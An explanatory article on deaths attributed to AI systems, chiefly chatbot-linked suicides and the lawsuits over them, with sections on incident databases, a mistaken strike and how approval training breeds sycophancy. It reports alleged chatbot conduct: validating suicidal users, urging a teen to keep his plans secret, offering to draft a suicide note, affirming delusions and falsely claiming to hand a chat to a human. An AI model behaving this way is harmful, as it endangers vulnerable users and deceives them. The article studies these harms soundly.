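# Deaths and injuries attributed to AI systems: chatbots and suicide, misidentified mushrooms, and mistaken military strikes

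## What does it mean to say that an AI system caused a harm?

An AI incident is an event in which the output of an AI system reportedly contributed to actual harm. Three kinds recur among the incidents that ended in death or serious injury. People have killed themselves after conversations in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged them or failed to point them towards help. People have eaten poisonous mushrooms and other toxic things after an app or a chatbot reportedly called them safe. Armed forces have hit civilians in campaigns where software helped to pick the targets, as in the US strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

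In all three kinds of case, a person took the last step, whether that was the chatbot user, the person who ate the mushrooms, or the officer who approved the strike. This does not rule out the software as a cause, but the claim that "the AI caused it" has to be argued for, and the argument can fail at several points.

### What goes in and what comes out

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition, from the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, is broad enough to cover all the software in these cases.

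A *language model* takes in text and produces text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing to predict the next fragment of a passage, then train it further to answer users. When somebody writes to ChatGPT, the model receives the conversation so far, assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. No step in that loop checks whether the reply is true or good for the reader. Developers rely on safeguards for that, including further training, filters, warnings and human review. Because the earlier conversation is part of the input, the same question can get a different reply in the thousandth message than in the first. This matters most for *companion chatbots*, which developers build to play a friend, partner or character over a long time.

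An *image classifier* takes in a picture and returns a ranked list of labels with scores. A mushroom app might return an edible species at 0.71, a deadly one at 0.18 and other species at lower scores. In many classifiers the scores add up to one across all the system's labels, so each score is relative to the others. The app can never return a species that is missing from its list of labels, however clear the photograph. The dangerous error is the false negative, in which the system labels a poisonous specimen safe. Many chatbots now accept photographs, so people can also use a language model to identify mushrooms.

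A *decision-support system* gathers data and recommends actions to the people who decide. In military targeting, the data may include satellite images, drone video, intercepted messages and lists of known sites, and the system produces candidate targets for an officer to approve or reject. Maven, the US military's AI targeting programme, now runs on a decision-support platform from the company Palantir. The officer's review is supposed to catch mistakes, but people tend to check a machine's output less carefully than a colleague's, a tendency called automation bias.

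### Presence, contribution and necessity

The weakest relation an AI system can have to a harm is to be present in the chain of events. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a leak in which lax access controls in a company's AI programme exposed employees' data. The database, a public collection of reports about AI harms, leaves such cases out because the AI did nothing to produce the leak. By the same reasoning, a death is not an AI incident merely because the person had used a chatbot for homework that week.

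A *contributing cause* makes a harm more likely or worse without being its only cause. An AI system's output is a contributing cause if, with everything else held the same, the harm would have been less likely or less severe without that output. For example, if a forager is already fairly sure that a poisonous mushroom is safe, and an app removes their last doubt by displaying "edible", the app's output contributed to the poisoning even if the forager might well have eaten the mushroom anyway.

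A still stronger claim is that the harm would not have happened without the system's output, which lawyers call but-for causation. This is a claim about one case rather than about odds, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the output had been different. The forager's poisoning has many but-for causes, including the app's label, the decision to cook the mushrooms and the rain that made them grow, so a system can be a but-for cause without being the main one. A system can also contribute to a harm without being a but-for cause. If an app and a friend both call the mushroom safe, and either would have been enough to persuade the forager, the forager would still have eaten it without the app.

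Atherton and McGregor's working test for the database is stricter than asking whether a system contributed to a harm, but looser than requiring that the harm could not have happened without it. Editors ask whether the specific harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. If the answer is no, the system is "implicated". Editors don't need proof, and a harm can count even if it might have happened anyway by another route. Atherton and McGregor warn that "implicated" does not mean that the system was solely responsible, that its developer acted unlawfully, or that a technical defect has been proven.

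The test doesn't specify what to put in the system's place, and that choice can change the answer. It makes little difference for a false "edible" label, since a cautious forager would probably survive with either a correct label or no app at all. It matters more for a chatbot that failed to respond well to a suicidal user. Without any chatbot, the person may have been in the same crisis, alone, but with one that urged them to seek help, they might have lived. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists a case that calls for the second comparison, in which OpenAI allegedly failed to intervene in ChatGPT conversations that preceded a Montreal web developer's suicide. Calling that omission a cause assumes a view of how a chatbot should have answered. For targeting software, the natural comparison is an older, slower process working from the same intelligence, which might have made the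 same mistake.

Courts have their own tests of causation, but there is no settled standard outside them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) noted that no consensus definition of an AI "incident" had emerged by July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses. The OECD requires actual harm for an incident, but accepts a system that "directly or indirectly leads" to it. The word "indirectly" could cover a system almost anywhere in the chain of events.

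### A scale of evidence

Assessing a causal claim requires knowing what kind of claim it is, who is making it, and on what basis. The table lists five kinds of evidence that recur in these cases, roughly from the weakest to the strongest as proof that a system contributed to a harm.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegation in a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) | What the plaintiff intends to prove, sometimes with quoted chat logs | Whether the quotations are complete, and whether the chats changed what the person did | "allegedly" |
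| Defendant's reply | Facts that the defendant concedes | The defendant's own account of the cause | Conceded facts plainly, the rest as the defendant's position |
| Press report from unnamed officials | That people with some access gave a reporter this account | Who they are, what they saw and what they left out | "reportedly" |
| Medical case report | The illness, the likely poison and the treatment | What the app or chatbot displayed, if the doctors know it only from the patient | "the doctors reported" |
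| Official or court finding | The point that the body decided | Every point that it did not decide | A plain statement that names the body |

The wording here mostly follows Atherton and McGregor. They tell editors to use "allegedly" for pending lawsuits, to state an admitted event directly while staying cautious about contested causation, and to state a formal finding as a finding. If a case settles without an admission, the wrongdoing remains alleged.

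The order is only rough. A company's admission of a fact that hurts its case can be stronger evidence than a newspaper's anonymous source. A chat log that both sides accept as genuine is good evidence of what the system wrote, but much weaker evidence of why somebody died. An official document is only as independent as the body that produced it. Atherton and McGregor observe that an institution's own papers can be authoritative about what it did and still "self-protective" about its responsibility, a caution that applies whenever an army investigates its own strike.

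### Two databases, and why neither gives a rate

Individual cases do not tell anyone how common such harms are. Readers who want a number usually turn to one of two public collections.

The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on contributors to send in material, mostly news articles, and on editors to decide whether each item belongs to a known incident or starts a new one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of these people had simply read an article and sent it in. The database held 1,460 incidents at the time, and by mid-November 2026 its numbering had reached 1828.

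The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". According to the OECD, one language model removes events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles. Software adds articles to an event for four days, and later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. The OECD does not independently verify the underlying stories.

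In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. The entries for 2 December include a Dutch company's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, filed as an incident, and Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction, filed as a hazard with "Physical (death)" as the type of harm. The OECD calls the tool an "automated media discourse monitor", which is a fair description. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper from February 2026, also presents its 14 themes as patterns of coverage.

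Such totals depend on what one counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched both collections for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. The OECD's monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. The AI Incident Database returned twelve matches for the same year, six of them about individuals. The other six were safety tests and broad reports, including one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. When the researchers asked a language model to tally the harms in those twelve records, it gave a range of 10,014 to 110,025.

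Even a perfectly clean count would not be a rate. Mengesha and colleagues, like Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, separate three quantities that a raw count mixes together:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

If the number of reported incidents doubles, the systems may have become twice as dangerous, twice as many people may be using them, or reporters may have become twice as interested. Booth (2026), writing in *TIME* about AI's potential for harm becoming clearer, cited the AI Incident Database for a 50% yearly rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024. The OECD notes on the front page of its incident monitor that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both statements can be true, but neither accounts for how often the systems were used.

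The last factor in the equation is probably small, and it varies from one kind of harm to another. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The report then has to reach the database and fall within its scope. If each filter let through half of the cases, fewer than 2% would enter the database. A suicide enters only if someone reads the chat history and talks about it. A poisoning enters only if the patient mentions the app and a doctor or reporter thinks it worth recording. For a military strike, the key records may be secret.

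The incidents that get recorded are also unrepresentative. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample of US-listed firms except Alphabet. This may reflect fame more than danger, since the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that relying on recorded incidents favours sudden, legally visible events over slow ones such as growing dependence on a chatbot. Its coders also assigned one primary failure to each incident, usually the one closest to the harm, so the totals omit more distant contributing causes.

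The editors' choices also affect how many incidents of each kind are recorded. Atherton added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. At least fifteen concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton had decided to work backwards through its local press. The group for chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal danger has eleven incidents worldwide. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as measures of how often harms occur.

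The number of uses is missing, because nobody files a report when a chatbot calms someone down or an app names a mushroom correctly. The AI Incident Database contrasts this with aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Chatbot conversations have no equivalent of the passenger mile.

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which press reports of harm can be checked against official records. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on its roads to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. Abraham and colleagues compared those filings with the AI Incident Database's self-driving records for January 2019 to February 2025. The database had zero to four incidents a month and the state had zero to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Shifting one series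 by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a significant match either. When the researchers sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, the two sources agreed 15.3% of the time, against 9.7% by chance. The comparison is imperfect because a few of the database's incidents happened outside California. Still, the press covers self-driving cars heavily, and its record carried almost no information about the collision record, so there is little reason to expect press reports to be a better guide to harms from chatbots or mushroom apps.

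The databases remain useful for finding cases, and a cleaned-up count gives a floor for the number of harms.

### Two records of one strike

Both collections have an entry on Minab. The OECD's, *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, is machine-generated. According to its summary, a US military AI system, "reportedly Claude" (Anthropic's language model), "caused a fatal targeting error" that killed 165 to 180 civilians. "Reportedly" qualifies only the system's name, not the claim that the system caused the error. Yet the same entry classes the event as a hazard because "no direct harm or incident has occurred".

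The OECD's procedure explains the contradiction. The software had grouped six Italian-language articles from 18 and 19 March, almost three weeks after the strike. Four were about Anthropic's policies and its dispute with the Pentagon over military use, and one was about AI companies hiring weapons experts. The sixth, on red lines for AI, was the only one for which the model noted a deadly strike. Three articles were classed as hazards, one as an incident and two as neither, so "hazard" won the vote. The entry's explanation repeats, word for word, the one for an article about Anthropic's court case, while its summary evidently drew on the red-lines article. As far as the entry reveals, the statement that an AI system caused the deaths rests on that single article, which a machine summarized without any human check.

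The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492*, which a human editor handled, is far more careful. Its title calls the system "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly implicated". According to the description, the school was on a US target list and may have been mistaken for a military site, possibly because of outdated data, while Maven was in use in the campaign's targeting workflow. This places the software in the chain of events but does not claim that it caused the harm. The entry labels the roles of Palantir and Anthropic "alleged", and one of its two attached articles, from *The Guardian*, argues that AI was wrongly blamed.

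But a machine filled in part of the record for Incident 1492, including a field from an MIT classification scheme for what a report presents as the main cause of the risk. The entry is "AI". A researcher who downloads the database and tallies that field will count Minab among the harms that AI caused.

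## What happened in the suicides linked to chatbots?

The best-known cases run from early 2023 to the spring of 2026 and involve three products: Chai, Character.AI and ChatGPT. Almost everything the public knows about them comes from chat logs that relatives found after the death and passed to a reporter or a lawyer. Relatives and lawyers choose the passages, and the company usually holds the only other copy, so an outsider can seldom tell what came before and after a quoted message. (In the United States, anyone with suicidal thoughts can call or text 988, and many other countries have a similar line.)

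### A Belgian father and "Eliza"

In March 2023 the newspaper *La Libre Belgique* reported the suicide of a man in his thirties whom it called Pierre. He worked in health research and had a wife and two young children. He had become desperate about climate change, and his widow told the newspaper that he no longer saw any human solution to it. For the last six weeks of his life he talked to Eliza, a character on Chai, an app where people chat with invented personalities.

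His widow compared his chats with Eliza to a drug that he took morning and evening. She read the logs only after he died. According to the newspaper, Eliza went along with whatever he brought up, and its messages moved from the climate to love and jealousy. It wrote that his wife and children were dead, and that he loved it more than his wife. Pierre suggested giving up his life if Eliza would look after the planet. The newspaper reported that Eliza did not dissuade him, and encouraged him to act so that they could be together.

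Pierre's widow, who knew him best, believes that he would be alive without these conversations, though she also described him as being in trouble before he started using the app. The excerpts support only the narrower claim that Pierre proposed the bargain himself and the chatbot's replies accepted it.

One of Chai's founders told *Vice* that it would be wrong to blame GPT-J, the open-source language model behind the app, because Chai had tuned it to be more emotional, fun and engaging. This is some of the better evidence in the case, since companies seldom volunteer such facts. Chai also announced a helpline notice that would appear beneath risky messages, but *Vice* still got dangerous answers when it tried the app for its report. The other evidence is one newspaper's reading of the logs and the widow's account, which are hard to check independently because both spouses' names are pseudonyms.

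### Sewell Setzer III and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a schoolboy in Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14, and died on 28 February 2024. Character.AI is a companion chatbot service where users choose or create a character for a language model to play. Setzer's favourite was modelled on Daenerys Targaryen, a queen from the television series *Game of Thrones*. He wrote to "Dany" dozens of times a day. Some of the chats were romantic or sexual, and in others the character played a friend who listened. A notice above each chat warned that the characters' words were made up. *The New York Times*, which reported the case in October 2024, wrote that he knew Dany was not a person.

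His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that month. She said he had withdrawn to his room, given up basketball and slept too little. His parents knew that he spent a lot of time on his phone, but not that he had become attached to a chatbot. They sent him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. Doctors had diagnosed mild Asperger's syndrome when he was younger, but his mother told the *Times* that he had never had serious mental health problems before.

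The app may have brought on the boy's decline, or he may have been becoming anxious anyway and taken refuge in it. The order of events doesn't show which, because he was diagnosed after he had started using the app.

The evidence in the logs is also mixed. When Setzer told the character that he was thinking about suicide, it objected strongly and pleaded with him not to hurt himself, in one reply published by the *Times*. Garcia's complaint describes another exchange, in which the character asked whether he had a plan and, when he expressed a doubt about it, allegedly answered that this was no reason not to go through with it. In their last exchange before his death, he did not mention suicide, but wrote that he could "come home" to the character right away, and it urged him to. A model playing a lover in a reunion scene would probably write the same thing to a user who was only role-playing.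 That explains the reply, but it doesn't make the product safe, because he had already told the same character about suicide.

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, offered condolences and announced new safeguards on the day the suit became public, including a pop-up that points users to a helpline. It denied the allegations in court, according to Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and in November 2025 it stopped letting minors chat directly with its characters. The company also told reporters that Setzer had rewritten some of the character's replies, and that the most sexually explicit lines were his. Character.AI allowed users to edit a character's messages, so if the company is right, the character's replies in a genuine log can include the user's own words.

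### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in southern California, died on 11 April 2025. His case is the best documented because his parents published long extracts from his chats and OpenAI answered them in court. Their suit was the first of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's law firm, Edelson PC, filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, begins its account in September 2024, when Raine was asking the chatbot about geometry and chemistry.

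His life had become more solitary by then. According to a *New York Times* article, a copy of which is in the AI Incident Database, he could set his own school schedule and often slept late into the day. He took out a paid ChatGPT account in January 2025. His family thought he was getting better. He went to the gym with his brother almost every night, his grades had improved, and he was looking forward to going back to school. His mother, a social worker and therapist, did not foresee his suicide either.

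According to the complaint, he began writing to ChatGPT in late autumn about his feelings. He described loneliness and anxiety, and a numbness after the deaths of his dog and grandmother. ChatGPT offered explanations for the numbness and invited him to say more. His use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. In March he spent an average of 3.7 hours a day on the service, often past two in the morning.

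The family first objects that ChatGPT validated nearly everything he wrote. When he asked whether he had a mental illness and said that knowing he could end his life calmed him, ChatGPT described this as a common way for anxious people to feel in control. The family's lawyers say a trusted adult might instead have worried and sent him to a professional.

They also accuse ChatGPT of drawing him away from his family. In March he told ChatGPT that it was his only friend, except perhaps his brother. Tuquero, who saw portions of the transcripts, reports that the answer was 384 words long. It said in part that his brother knew only the version of him that he let people see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was "still your friend". Later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that somebody would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and proposed that their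 chat be "the first place where someone actually sees you". This is the hardest of the published passages to defend, because Raine was describing a way to be rescued and ChatGPT argued against it.

Five days before his death, he told ChatGPT that he did not want his parents to blame themselves. It replied that he did not owe them his survival and offered to draft a suicide note. The family alleges that in the last conversation, ChatGPT answered practical questions about his preparations and also told him he could talk about why he was asking.

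The fourth allegation concerns OpenAI's monitoring software, which scores messages for the probability that they contain self-harm content. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 messages in Raine's account, scoring 181 above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. OpenAI never cut off a conversation, although ChatGPT did refuse him a picture of a public figure. The software gave a score of 0% to the last photograph he uploaded, hours before he died.

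The lawyers present these scores as what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time, but some may come from running the chats through OpenAI's moderation tool afterwards. Outside developers can use that tool, and the family already had the figures when it first sued, before OpenAI had answered. OpenAI would be in a worse position if it had 377 warnings on file and did nothing than if its tool would have produced them only when run on the chats. The software also evidently failed to recognize what the last photograph showed, since it gave it a score of zero.

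In a court filing on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it (Insurance Journal, 2025). It said ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that in his last weeks he had reached out to people around him, who ignored him. Silberling (2025), in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, adds that OpenAI pointed to a history of depression and to a medication that can worsen suicidal thoughts. The company also argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT, because its terms forbid using it for suicide or self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said Raine had used ChatGPT in just the way OpenAI had programmed it to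 act.

The argument about terms of use is relevant to who is liable, but hardly at all to what caused the death. The 100 referrals are more important, and they are probably real. Even Fortune (2025), summarising the parents' first complaint, wrote that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources, though it often did not. Journalists at *The Washington Post*, who received Raine's account data from the family's lawyers, counted 74 warnings against suicide, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. OpenAI's figure includes referrals to trusted people as well as to crisis services, which may explain why it is higher.

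Whether 100 referrals is a lot depends on what they are compared with. They average about one every two days over seven months, in an account that by April saw more than 300 chats a day. If each had answered a different flagged message, they would cover roughly a quarter of the 377, or more than half of the 181 with a score above 50%. The complaint's most quoted number, ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide against Raine's 213, is also hard to interpret, because a message that gives the number of a suicide hotline counts as a mention. A referral on one day does not make up for an offer to draft a suicide note on another. Neither count shows what ChatGPT wrote at the moments that mattered.

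One exchange seems to support both OpenAI and Raine's family. After an earlier suicide attempt, Raine told ChatGPT that he had tried to get his mother to notice the marks and that she had not said anything. ChatGPT replied that he was not invisible to it. OpenAI can cite this as a cry for help that a person missed, while the family can argue that this was when ChatGPT took his mother's place instead of telling him to go back and speak to her. Both readings are fair, and the second is about what the product did.

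If Raine had lived with suicidal thoughts for years, ChatGPT did not start them, but it could still have contributed to his death. His history also raises the question of what changed in the spring of 2025. ChatGPT is one possible answer, and isolation, bereavement and medication are others. The published extracts make it hard to believe that the chats had no effect, but they don't show how large it was.

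In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI disputed the context of the family's quotations, complaining that they were selective, but did not say they were invented. The company said it had filed the transcripts under seal. A December update added that the family wanted only a select portion to stay sealed, so more of the record may become public.

### Seven suits at once

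On 6 November 2025 two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, announced seven more suits against OpenAI. Four of the suits involved deaths, of people aged 17, 23, 26 and 48. All Global News counted three suicides and four psychotic episodes, but The Washington Post's *74 suicide warnings* (2025) described the Raines as the first of five families with wrongful-death claims before December, which implies four deaths in the November group.

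Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old college student in Texas, had used ChatGPT since before the spring of 2024, at first for homework and recipes. His family says his use changed after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Tuquero reports that the exchanges became intense and that Shamblin and the chatbot were eventually writing "I love you" to each other. He died in July 2025. His family alleges that in his last conversation with ChatGPT, he considered waiting until after his brother's graduation, and it replied that missing the graduation would not be a failure. If the log is accurate, ChatGPT also told him that it was handing the conversation over to a human, although it had no function for doing so.

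Joshua Enneking, who was 26, likewise talked to ChatGPT at length just before his death. The 17-year-old had discussed suicide with it for a month, according to his father. The oldest of the four had used ChatGPT for years before he allegedly came to believe that it was sentient. His case differs from Raine's but resembles those of the three surviving plaintiffs, who describe delusions or breakdowns. OpenAI responded that it was reviewing the filings. In December another family sued over a man who had killed his mother and then himself, so the litigation now also covered harm to people other than users.

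### Three adults: Gordon, Carrier and Madison

Austin Gordon died at 40 in October 2025, two months after the Raines sued. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) draws on court documents and interviews with his former partner, Megan Jones. He had used ChatGPT since early 2023, mostly for silly stories and jokes. By late 2024 he and the chatbot had nicknames for each other, and it had several times called itself his "digital father". After he broke up with Jones in 2025, he confided in it about her. It advised him against trying to get back together just then, and promised that he could keep talking to it no matter what he did. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued in January 2026. In her complaint she blames sycophancy, humanlike features and a memory that carried personal details between conversations.

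Gordon's logs allow a rough before-and-after comparison. On Valentine's Day 2024, he told ChatGPT that he loved it, just to see what would happen, and it replied, "I appreciate you too." In 2025, when ChatGPT was using GPT-4o, he told it nearly the same thing and it replied, "I love you too." The change in model may not fully explain the difference, because by then ChatGPT also had a long history of conversations with him to draw on. Few of the other cases allow even this rough a comparison.

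Alice Carrier's mother, a Canadian, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 11 June 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Carrier had confided in ChatGPT on the night she died, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, and her mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Carrier appears to be the Montreal web developer in Atherton's roundup, whose case depends on what OpenAI allegedly failed to do.

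Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old from Alabama, began using ChatGPT in December 2024 for help with emails and expenses. She died in June 2025. Her family sued a year later, and the case became widely known in July 2026. *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide* (Dupré, 2026) reports the lawsuit's claim that GPT-4o fed her grandiose religious delusions, told her she was prophetic rather than delusional, and described her death as something other than suicide. OpenAI did not respond to Dupré's request for comment. Raine talked explicitly about suicide, which a filter could in principle detect. Someone who believes she is fulfilling a prophecy may hardly use the word, so the dangerous output in her case is the chatbot's agreement with her delusions weeks earlier.

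OpenAI gave a general response to the later suits in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026). It asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. It also warned that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to bring a number of new cases, which they did.

### Mathias Habib, and how many cases there are now

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh, Lebanon, died in April 2026, the most recent death among the prominent lawsuits. His father, Charbel Habib, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October. Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, and his family saw nothing to worry about. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that, according to the suit, this changed when he mentioned a book about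 Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. ChatGPT allegedly began acting as a philosophy mentor and introduced bleak existential ideas he had not asked for.

In late March he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. The family alleges that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone, and that it wrote admiringly of the deaths of ancient Stoics. On 22 April he asked for help scheduling social media posts to appear after his death, and it allegedly complied. If the log supports the family's account, ChatGPT failed in a relatively easy case, because the risk was clear from that request alone.

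The rest of the complaint is harder to judge. Charbel Habib told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that "eudaimonia", the Greek word for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, but any conversation about ancient ethics would use both words often. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that the boy was healthy, with no history of mental illness, and that the police found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, OpenAI's argument against the Raines about earlier risk factors has little support here. But the absence of a known history is weak evidence about a 15-year-old, as Raine's family had also believed that their son was doing well.

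By the time Habib died, OpenAI had added parental controls, in September 2025, and withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT, in February 2026, so his last conversations were probably with a newer model. Eight US states sued OpenAI on the same day as his father. The company replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for younger users and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). One of those protections, a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, came out in August 2026, four months after Habib died.

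Habib's is one of 33 suits against OpenAI that the San Francisco court was handling together on 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal. A year earlier there had been fewer than ten. Not all of the suits concern a suicide. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports that one plaintiff, a disabled man with bipolar disorder, survived an attempt that followed a manic episode. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued on the same day as Habib's father, say that they went through psychosis and are recovering. The total also leaves out suits against other companies, and deaths like Pierre's that were reported in a newspaper but not brought before this court.

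Governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, British Columbia in September and the eight states in October. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and they cite suicides among their examples (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Adding these suits to the private ones would therefore count some deaths twice. Nobody publishes a reliable number of suicides in which a chatbot's output allegedly played a part. The cases described here total eleven, excluding the man who killed his mother.

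### What recurs and what differs

Most of these people used the product for a long time before anything went wrong, and most began with something ordinary like homework, jokes or expenses. Setzer's chats lasted ten months, Raine's about seven and Gordon's more than two years. The exceptions are Pierre, who chatted for six weeks, and Habib, who discussed philosophy for three months after years of harmless use. In several cases the conversations became more frequent and more intimate at the same time, so the logs don't show how much effect each change had.

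Secrecy is another common feature of these cases. Pierre's wife, Setzer's parents and the Raines all learned what the chats contained only after the death, and Habib's family waited three months for information from the investigators who had his devices. This pattern partly reflects how cases become public, since there is usually no death, lawsuit or article if a relative reads the chats in time and gets help. Raine's is the only main case in which the logs allegedly show the chatbot itself arguing for keeping a secret.

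Earlier distress is common in these cases but not universal, and its significance is disputed. Pierre was in despair about the climate, and Raine, by OpenAI's account, had been suicidal for years. Setzer's diagnosis came after he started using Character.AI. Madison's family describes delusions that grew while she used a chatbot, and Habib's family knows of no illness. Unhappy people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so some overlap between distress and chatbot use would exist even if chatbots did no harm.

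Most of the suits against OpenAI involve GPT-4o, but it was also ChatGPT's standard model for more than a year, with hundreds of millions of users, and the lawyers built their cases around it. Like the databases' totals, the number of suits is therefore not a rate. The change in the replies to Gordon is better evidence against GPT-4o. Pierre and Setzer died after using other companies' models, and Habib probably used a later one, so the problem predates GPT-4o and may have outlasted it.

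The cases differ most in what the software allegedly did. Chai's Eliza and Character.AI's Dany played lovers who wanted the user to join them. ChatGPT allegedly gave Raine practical help, confirmed Madison's delusions, and taught Habib a philosophy in which death looked noble. Carrier's mother says the chatbot's design left her daughter without help. Raine's chats and Habib's last ones could have triggered a safeguard that detects explicit requests, but Setzer's final messages would not have, and Madison's might not have until very late.

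## Why did chatbots go along with suicidal users?

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company has trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and point them towards help. ChatGPT often did this, but it also allegedly offered to draft a suicide note. Although outsiders can't trace a particular reply to its cause, four things make harmful replies more likely: training on human approval, the accumulated text of a long conversation, a character or stored memory that sets the tone, and warning scores that trigger no action.

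In an invented example, a student named Tomas tells a chatbot that he is worn out and that his friends wouldn't notice if he stopped turning up. The chatbot could agree with him: "That sounds exhausting. It makes sense to pull back from people who don't notice you." Or it could question what he said: "That sounds exhausting. Would they really not notice? You could text one of them tonight." Both replies are kind, and a filter for dangerous instructions wouldn't catch either of them.

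### Training on approval

Developers commonly refine a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score *r*. They choose the scores so that the differences between them match people's choices as closely as possible. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the most widely used formula:

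probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 60% of raters prefer the reply that agrees with Tomas, its score ends up higher than the other reply's by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. The score doesn't record why they preferred it. Some may have found it more supportive, and others may have shared Tomas's view of his friends.

Developers next adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring replies more often, while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. In the idealised case, the result is:

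new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Here β stands for how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose the model started with a 20% chance of giving the agreeing reply and an 80% chance of giving the questioning one. Training raises the chance of the agreeing reply to 27% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 5. In the second case, a mild preference among raters has become the model's usual answer. This is one origin of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

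Approval training doesn't always make chatbots more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user had stated or hinted at a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger batch made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. But these questions had answers that a rater could look up. A rater can't look up whether Tomas's friends would miss him, so approval training probably does less to discourage agreement in conversations like his.

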